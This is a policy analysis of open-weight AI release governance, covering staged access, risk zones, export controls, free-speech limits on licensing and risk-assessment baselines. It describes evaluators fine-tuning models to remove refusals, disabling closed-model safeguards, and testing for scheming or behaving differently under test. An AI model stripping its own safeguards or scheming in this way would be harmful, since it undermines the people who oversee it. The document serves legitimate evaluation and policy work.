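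The institute's main concern is competition with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The institute attributes part of the gap to irregular American releases, which developers cannot plan around.

Because companies would join voluntarily, this design would not constrain a laboratory that did not want the antitrust protection. The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test would delay a release the company had promised. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow. A suitable model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to help rivals copy a company's best work.

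If the evaluators asked only about marginal risk, this range would shift whenever a more capable Chinese model raised the baseline. An American model that would have failed in May could then pass in August without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable, and recommend that developers periodically reconsider their thresholds.

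### Widening access in stages

Staged release can be part of any of these designs. A developer can adopt it voluntarily, or a regulator can make it a condition of approval. Thinking Machines describes five kinds of access, each of which produces different evidence or gives defenders something different to do:

1. Selected defenders use the model over the internet to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
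2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's weights and internal workings.
4. The public uses a monitored service, which lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

The second kind of access is especially informative about an open release, because users can change how the model behaves much as they could with downloaded weights. If they find dangerous modifications, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

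A developer can begin a hosted trial on modest evidence because it can end the trial within hours. Unlike the earlier stages of release, publishing the weights cannot be undone, so it needs stronger evidence. The monitored service supplies only part of that evidence, because people who plan serious crimes have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

Thinking Machines wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, so the process does not automatically end in publication. A model it holds back may become safe enough to publish later as defences improve. The company has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next step, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. A regulator would need answers to these questions before turning the stages into a rule.

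Inkling was a comparatively easy case. Thinking Machines judged that the model added little to existing risks, so the company did not have to decide how much defences would need to improve before it released a more dangerous one.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues' framework offers a way to connect a risk assessment to a decision. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, wrote it with Z.ai and published it in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

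- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the original model and for copies that people have modified to cause harm. The developer may publish the weights with documentation.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take protective measures. The developer limits or stages access, for instance by offering a hosted service while it evaluates whether to release the weights.
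- **Red:** The model has crossed a line set for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

The zone depends on what the model can do after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it, who might use it, where they might use it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want assessors to judge these factors together and to apply a lower danger threshold to open models than to closed ones, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted service may rule out publishing the weights.

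Society's ability to withstand harm is hard to use in this way for an open release, because the weights reach every country at once, including those where hospitals and utilities have the weakest security. A developer that considered only its home market could put a model in the green zone when it belonged in the yellow zone for much of the world.

The amount of testing also depends on the model's strength. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can no longer suspend it, so the remaining measures are up to others. Download sites can check users' identities, hosts can watch for abuse, and companies can warn one another about incidents.

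### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried a short staged release three months before the framework appeared. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit software flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

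Z.ai had good reason to be cautious. It wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later part of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32% and the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% and 77%. Z.ai could not defend the release as Thinking Machines had defended Inkling's, because GLM-5.3 was well ahead of its open rivals on this test.

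Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of structured access, with vetted partners first, wider access next and the weights last. Since Z.ai co-wrote the framework, the company is partly assessing its own conduct. The stages also overlapped more than this description suggests. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. According to eWeek, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

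Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after what it described as two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Z.ai had set the length of the delay before the evaluation began, but the schedule didn't specify which results would have stopped publication. The model card reports benchmark scores but no findings from the evaluation.

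Two weeks is also a short time for defenders. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. If the maintainers had first learned of these flaws on 14 August, they would have had to fix about 174 a day to finish before the weights came out. Z.ai may have warned some maintainers earlier, but users are not protected until they install the fixes.

Z.ai kept limited control over GLM-5.3 through the licence. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service, IT之家 reports. Smaller hosts and people who run private copies need no such review. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction for their closed models,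 requiring organisations to register to use the versions most capable of exploiting flaws.

### Weights published abroad

A national licence binds only developers within a government's reach, so a US regulator could not have required Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to wait even two weeks. Many of the strongest open models come from China. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter in mid-2026. NTIA warned in 2024 that American restrictions would leave the risks in place if other capable countries did not adopt similar ones.

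How much this weakens a licence depends on how the model under review compares with the open models already available. Stopping an American company from publishing a model weaker than GLM-5.3 would protect almost nobody, because attackers could download GLM-5.3 instead. But if the model were far stronger than any open one, blocking it would keep a new capability out of circulation, at least until a foreign developer caught up. Requiring a licence only for models that exceed the best available open weights would therefore avoid much of the objection. The delay might last only a few months, but defenders could use that time.

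Governments can also regulate the companies that distribute foreign models, as MacCarthy proposes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a related debate about making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Such measures would be easier to defend if they applied to any model that had failed a published test, wherever its developer was based.

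The exporting country can impose its own controls, and China has begun to. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions, many of them related to AI, to its list of prohibited or restricted technology exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of these would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. While the ministry considers the draft, companies must register exports of these technologies beforehand, so China already has a form of notice scheme.

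It is less clear whether posting weights on a public site counts as an export. Companies have to register when they sell or license a technology abroad, transfer control of it to a foreign owner, or do anything else the ministry later specifies. An open-weight licence that anyone in the world can accept might count as licensing abroad. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that the government is not stopping open releases now but is making clear that it can. The ministry's purposes may also differ from a safety regulator's. If it wants to protect a commercial advantage, it could block the release of a harmless model and allow the release of a dangerous one.

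### What export controls can still reach

American export controls can apply to weights before publication. When the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models by letter in June, it relied on its power over emerging technologies essential to national security and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department treated access to a hosted model as an export, a new legal position that a court might reject. Sending the weights themselves abroad is closer to what export law ordinarily covers.

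Publishing a model's weights removes that opportunity. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of some advanced closed models under export control but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule later that year. Such an exclusion is hard to avoid. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

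Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports such controls, lists several in a 2025 article: advanced chips, the networks that connect them, advanced memory, and knowledge of how to build models. The machines that make advanced chips are another chokepoint. Someone who has downloaded a model as large as Kimi K3 still needs powerful chips to run it, and a laboratory needs many more to train its successor.

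US chip controls barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced American chips, but the companies appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries, and data centres grew quickly in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department posted a rule against such remote access. The rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that the department considers the practice to have been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on the department's earlier statements.

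Controls at these points slow a developer down without examining its models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that although export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open models, partly because laboratories found ways to use less computing. A shortage of chips also delays a safe model as much as a dangerous one. Export controls can give defenders more time, but a government still has to test a model to know whether it is safe to publish.

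### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights also faces a constitutional objection. American courts are highly suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before someone speaks, which lawyers call a prior restraint. That suspicion extends to weights only if they count as speech under the First Amendment.

The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. A federal district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The case has limited force as precedent because an appeals court that had agreed with Bernstein withdrew its ruling,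 and the government relaxed the rules before the case reached a final decision.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) distinguishes weights from Bernstein's program because programmers write source code that others can read and use it to explain ideas to one another, while nobody learns an idea by reading a trillion numbers. Another article in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion and describes language models as models of expressive activity with a claim to be "pure speech". On that view, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and limited no more speech than necessary.

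Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It questions whether a model's answers are communications from one human to another, since a chatbot can express opinions that its developer and its user both reject. But it does not claim that weights and outputs fall entirely outside the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein's distinction seems persuasive for a rule about what a model can do in a cyberattack, because the danger comes from running the weights, not reading them. It would be less persuasive if officials refused a licence because they disliked a model's political answers. No court has settled the matter, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

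Strong protections would probably resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and to prove their case there. A licence for weights that followed these rules would put the burden of proof back on the government, so it would resemble notice with a waiting period and lose much of the advantage that licensing has when tests are inconclusive. Courts have been more lenient towards permit systems that do not judge the content of speech, so a regulator could improve its chances in court by basing decisions only on measured capabilities.

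This objection applies less to the other designs. Monitoring restricts nothing at first, although compulsory disclosure can raise its own free-speech questions. Companies would enter the antitrust safe harbour by choice.

### Delay for defenders and small developers

If a review keeps a model from attackers, defenders cannot use it either. In the senators' example, the company that turned to a Chinese model to investigate a breach was Hugging Face. Its security team investigated the July 2026 breach with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published on 16 June. If a 45-day wait had begun that day, the weights would have come out on 31 July, and the team might have had to work without them.

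Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should preserve a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. It also argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. For open models, these companies can deal only with misuse that happens through a hosted service.

Regulators can reduce the delay by starting the review earlier. If a developer submits a nearly finished model while preparing the release, the waiting period may add no time. Staged access can also give defenders the model before the public gets the weights. Large software companies and infrastructure operators would benefit most, because officials and developers know whom to invite. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely to be invited. Thinking Machines adds that the stages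 must move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful, since a capability that seems exceptional may be common six months later.

For small developers, the cost of a review may be a greater problem than the delay. A university group may not have the outside testers and legal department that a large laboratory can pay for. Tse and colleagues' simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier is a reasonable answer, and it would add little work to most open-weight releases.

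A regulator should not use size alone to decide which models get this lighter treatment. NTIA noted that people make child sexual abuse images with open models far smaller than the 10-billion-parameter threshold in its definition of powerful models. A small, specialised biology model might also be dangerous. Small developers would therefore still need an inexpensive first test of what their models can do, and the regulator could run that test itself to spare many of them the cost.

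## What must a risk assessment test, and against what baseline?

Even an inexpensive first test has to start from some idea of what could go wrong. A thorough risk assessment goes through six steps, shown here for Heron, the invented model:

1. The testers describe a harm and the person who might cause it, such as a criminal with some programming experience who wants to shut down a hospital's network.
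2. They measure how well Heron performs the tasks this attack would need.
3. They modify copies of Heron in the ways the attacker could, and repeat the measurements.
4. They compare the results with what the attacker could do without Heron.
5. They work out how wrong the results could be, and in which direction.
6. The developer or regulator compares the evidence with a limit on acceptable risk and decides whether to allow the release.

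Steps 3 and 4 are where an assessment of open weights differs most from one of a hosted model.

### Choosing the attacker

Developers often define the attacker only vaguely, Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, someone with two years and a laboratory may be able to do much more harm than an equally skilled programmer with only a weekend.

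Zhang wants testers to write down this profile before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it begins. Otherwise a developer could choose an attacker the model didn't help after seeing the results.

Open weights often call for two profiles, one of whoever alters the model and one of whoever carries out the attack.

The profile also determines which tests are relevant. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's approach for its model gpt-oss. In biology, OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, so it tests whether a model can supply practical knowledge that a trained scientist would have. In cyber, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. It therefore tests whether a model can carry out attacks by itself,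 which matters more to such groups than help with writing code.

### Why tests of the unmodified model understate the risk

According to Zhang, testers measure dangerous abilities mainly by running automated tests, asking experts to draw out harmful behaviour, or holding uplift trials, which compare how well people perform with and without the model. Most automated tests measure harm only indirectly. For example, a model may find the mistake in a written laboratory protocol but be unable to guide a novice through the experiment.

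The wording of the questions can also change the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a short prompt supplied by Z.ai for mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Refusals can distort the results far more, because a released model's score reflects both its abilities and what it is trained to answer. One of OpenAI's tests consists of questions that require long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After OpenAI fine-tuned the model, it exceeded the estimated expert score of about 20%. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model had no useful knowledge.

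Refusals do not hide ability in every test. OpenAI's model never refused its cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 attempted all ten of the exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards, so removing refusals would have added little to those results. But GLM-5.2 did refuse most openly malicious cyber requests and some sensitive biology questions. CAISI did not test copies with the refusal training removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

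In a full worst-case test, testers first train the model to stop refusing, then train it to be better at the dangerous task. The second step could give it abilities the released version lacks. Tse and colleagues would also have testers try other changes, such as compressing the model, merging it with another or editing its weights directly. They say outside auditors need full access to the weights for this work.

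Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. If so, ordinary tests will understate the risk most for the largest models. Worst-case tests cost more because testers have to train the model as well as prompt it, and Casper and colleagues say this expense is a particular obstacle to checking thousands of published models.

### The argument for lower thresholds

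A developer might set a capability threshold above which a model needs stronger safeguards or must stay private. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights because more people can misuse them and their use isn't monitored.

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If the model gives working help half the time, about five people succeed. Once the weights are public, all 100 can use the model without those safeguards. The number of successes would stay at about five only if the model gave working help 5% of the time.

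These invented numbers assume that the hosted safeguards work well. If the safeguards stop only 20 people, 40 succeed with the hosted model, and the equivalent limit for open weights is 40%, not much lower than the original 50%. So how far to lower the threshold for open weights depends partly on how well safeguards actually protect closed models. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to raise thresholds over time if the many people who examine open models find and fix dangers.

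An assessor can easily count the danger from fine-tuning twice. Tse and colleagues' threshold applies to the capability of the model as released, and it is lower partly because attackers can fine-tune the model. If testers have already removed the model's refusals and trained it for an attack, their result includes that danger. The larger number of possible attackers and the lack of monitoring are still reasons for a lower threshold, but the assessor should not count fine-tuning again.

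### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI played the role of an attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker had machine learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement-learning methods to reward the model for answering unsafe requests until its refusal rate was close to zero. This did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities. OpenAI also trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It did not release these modified models.

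The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. The study also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI trained the biology version on expert questions and faulty laboratory protocols, and to search the web during tasks. The table shows its results on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

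| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
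| Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Set by 12 scientists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Even after the extra training, the model was worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. These tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because both came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

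Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens their conclusion that the release added little risk.

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a separate set of professional-level puzzles. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They also tested the models on five simulated networks, where every attempt without hints failed.

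Many of the failures came from using time and tools poorly or giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. A better harness could correct some of these problems. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the results, and none added more than four percentage points. However, they acknowledge that their harness was simpler than some that other researchers had used successfully.

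An attacker might instead just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need with this formula:

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where n = k<sup>α</sup>

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. In a hypothetical case where *p* is 5%, an attacker would need 28 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success if *α* is 1, and about 730 if *α* is 0.5. For the real model, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

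OpenAI justified the release on both absolute and comparative grounds. The modified model was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below the "High" level, and it was not much more capable than the open models people could already download. OpenAI published the weights even though Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

### What outside reviewers could check

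During the study, OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its methods, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but it did not change its conclusions.

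METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A weakness in that test could therefore affect whether a model reached the "High" level. OpenAI added training data more like ProtocolQA and reran the models on a corrected version of the test, since the earlier version had overestimated their performance.

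OpenAI said it adopted nine of the recommendations. METR counted eight as fully implemented and one, an urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", as partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but they do not know which results would have led it to withhold the weights.

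METR also points out a case the study did not cover. A biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which somebody else could then misuse.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines took a similar approach in July 2026 for Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly assessed marginal risk.

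It began with three sets of internal tests. The first measured what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content, as well as tasks in which the models could use tools. The third combined text, images and audio in 17 languages, and paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones. Both models' results were in line with other open-weight models' on all three sets.

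The four outside organisations each tested a different area before the release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules on its behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to obtain help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
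- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage work or behave differently when it recognised a test.

The organisations found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models and, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards. Each organisation assessed a different area, so only FAR.AI provided an outside check on weapons and cyberattacks.

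Thinking Machines fine-tuned "helpful-only" variants of its model not to refuse requests. In the worst-case test, these variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to other open-weight models. The company does not describe giving them the kind of further training in biology or hacking that OpenAI carried out. The result is therefore good evidence about an attacker who removes the refusals, but weaker evidence about one who also spends millions of dollars training the model in a dangerous skill.

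Thinking Machines judged that capability scores alone were not enough, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous areas. But its published account omits the scores and the names of those models, both of which other researchers would need to check the comparison or update it after a stronger model appeared.

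### How rare such assessments are

Most developers of open-weight models do less than this. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 model families met their four criteria for "proportional evaluation", which is meant to account for risks that tests designed for closed models leave out. The review period includes the release of gpt-oss but ends before that of Inkling.

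The finding is about how well the models were tested, not how dangerous they are. A weak model that met none of the criteria could still be harmless, but users of most of these families have little evidence of what an attacker could do after modifying the weights.

### Marginal risk and its appeal

Both companies relied on marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the way to judge the risks of openness. Under the report's definition, a release can decrease a given risk as well as increase it.

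Marginal risk is an attractive measure because it captures what the release itself would change. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a textbook, withholding it deprives people of its benefits without protecting anyone. The same applies if attackers already have an equally good open model. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such alternatives.

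Models with similar test scores can pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning, ease of running a model and the rate of false answers as factors that might explain the difference. A small model that runs on a laptop could add risk even if a much larger open model had scored higher on every test.

### How small increases add up

Judging each release only against the one before it can allow a large total increase. Suppose that regulators have a reliable scale of risk, that the best open model scores 20, and that they permit any release that adds no more than five points. Five developers then publish models in turn:

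| Release | Risk score | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 29 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 35 | 3 | 15 |

Every release passes, although the total increase is three times the permitted amount. The regulators would have stopped a single developer from going directly from 20 to 35.

Test error makes this harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide for some of their results. A test that imprecise might show no clear difference between any release and the one before it, even if the last model was plainly more dangerous than the first.

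The same problem can arise when developers release models at about the same time. If two developers are about to publish equally capable models, each can say that its own model adds nothing because the other will soon be available. Both statements may be true, but attackers still gain a new capability.

One solution is to measure every release from the same baseline and limit the total increase in risk. With a limit of ten points above the original 20, regulators would stop the fourth release. This may seem unfair to the fourth developer, whose model adds no more risk than the first one did. It may also achieve little if a developer in another country publishes a similar model a month later. Without a limit on the total, however, regulators would never count the accumulated risk against any single release.

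Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually bring open models to the "High" level or beyond even if no single release made a clear jump. They also expect that small open models could eventually reach that level.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are another possible baseline. Testers often express the gap between open and closed models as a delay in months, which they calculate by comparing the release dates of an open model and a closed one of similar ability.

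In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. It combined results from tests in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, using a statistical method developed for exams. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gets more credit for solving problems that other models cannot.

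On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model appeared to be only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more reliable. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it had less opportunity to choose favourable ones. Some of its tests were also not public, so the models were less likely to have been trained on the questions.

The gap also depends on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to follow a long plan. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

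Outside government, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index.

| Open model | What the tests measured | Tester | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas combined | CAISI | 8 months |
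| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | General capability | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |

All of these figures show open models months behind, but they do not show a steady trend, because the testers used different models and tasks.

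The gap gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI points out, but an open-weight model can be dangerous while it still trails closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A closed model could have done the same months earlier, but that would not have made users of those releases any safer.

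### How the baseline can decide the result

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 supports opposite conclusions depending on which models K3 is compared with. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI. K3 was therefore a substantial advance on the previous month's best open model but far behind the closed models. The Decoder also reports a large gap on ExploitBench, where the leading US models averaged 76.2%, more than twice K3's score.

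The choice becomes more complicated once safeguards come into the comparison. Suppose that a programmer with no security training can complete 40 of 100 attack tasks with Heron. The apparent effect of releasing Heron depends on what the same programmer would use otherwise:

| Alternative to Heron | Tasks completed | Apparent effect of Heron |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and no AI | 10 | 30 more |
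| The best open model already available | 38 | 2 more |
| A leading closed model with its safeguards on | 15 | 25 more |
| The same closed model with its safeguards off | 70 | 30 fewer |

These numbers are invented, but testers do face this choice. In the K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI turned off the outer safeguards, such as filters, on the closed US models to measure the most those models could do. The results are a good measure of technical progress, but the public cannot use the models in that form, so the results do not show how much help a criminal can get from a closed model today.

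OpenAI made a similar choice when it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues used this version to approximate what someone might achieve by getting around o3's safeguards, or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The comparison is fair if many attackers can do that, but if few can, a model weaker than o3 could still give most attackers new capabilities.

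The right baseline is whatever the attacker in the scenario can obtain. For most criminals, this is the best model available to them, whether an open model they can run or a closed model with its safeguards on. A well-resourced group may know how to defeat those safeguards, so closed models without safeguards may be a better baseline for that group. An assessment that covers both kinds of attacker needs both comparisons.

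Testers also need to treat the open models they compare equally. If they fine-tune Heron for cyberattacks but leave its rivals unchanged, they will exaggerate the risk that Heron adds, and they will underestimate it if they fine-tune only the rivals. Fine-tuning every model is expensive, so OpenAI's approach of accepting an overestimate is a reasonable compromise when the model still appears to add little risk. It is less useful when the model appears to add a lot, because testers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the extra training.

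### From uncertain results to a decision

Small differences in scores should rarely decide a release. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint study of K3 published later that month. If a regulator had set a limit of 23%, the model would have passed on the first score and failed on the second.

Testers can sometimes tell the direction of an error even when they cannot measure its size. A simple harness, limited training data and few attempts tend to understate what a model can do. Leaving rival open models unmodified tends to overstate the marginal risk. The case for release is strong if a model falls well below the limit even though all the likely errors would make it look more dangerous than it is. A score just below the limit gives little reassurance if the main errors make the model look safer than it is.

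More testing may not resolve uncertainty about the risks of the most capable models. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out, despite extensive evaluations, that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer of open weights has to decide how much of this kind of uncertainty it will accept before it releases a model.

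METR would prefer developers to publish their risk thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because new tests sometimes require changes, it suggests as a compromise that developers share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them. A developer could still release a model that exceeded a threshold, but it could not quietly change the threshold after seeing the results.

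## What would public comment add, and what could be published?

METR's proposal would let outsiders see a developer's risk threshold before the tests begin, and public comment would also let them challenge it. A regulator could ask for comments on the rules and test methods it applies to every model, or on whether a company should publish a particular set of weights. US law normally requires agencies to take comments on binding rules but not on individual approvals.

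### Rules and individual approvals

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 distinguishes between rulemaking, in which an agency sets policy for the future, and adjudication, in which it decides a particular case. Licensing decisions count as adjudication, according to the guide *Administrative Procedure Act* from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

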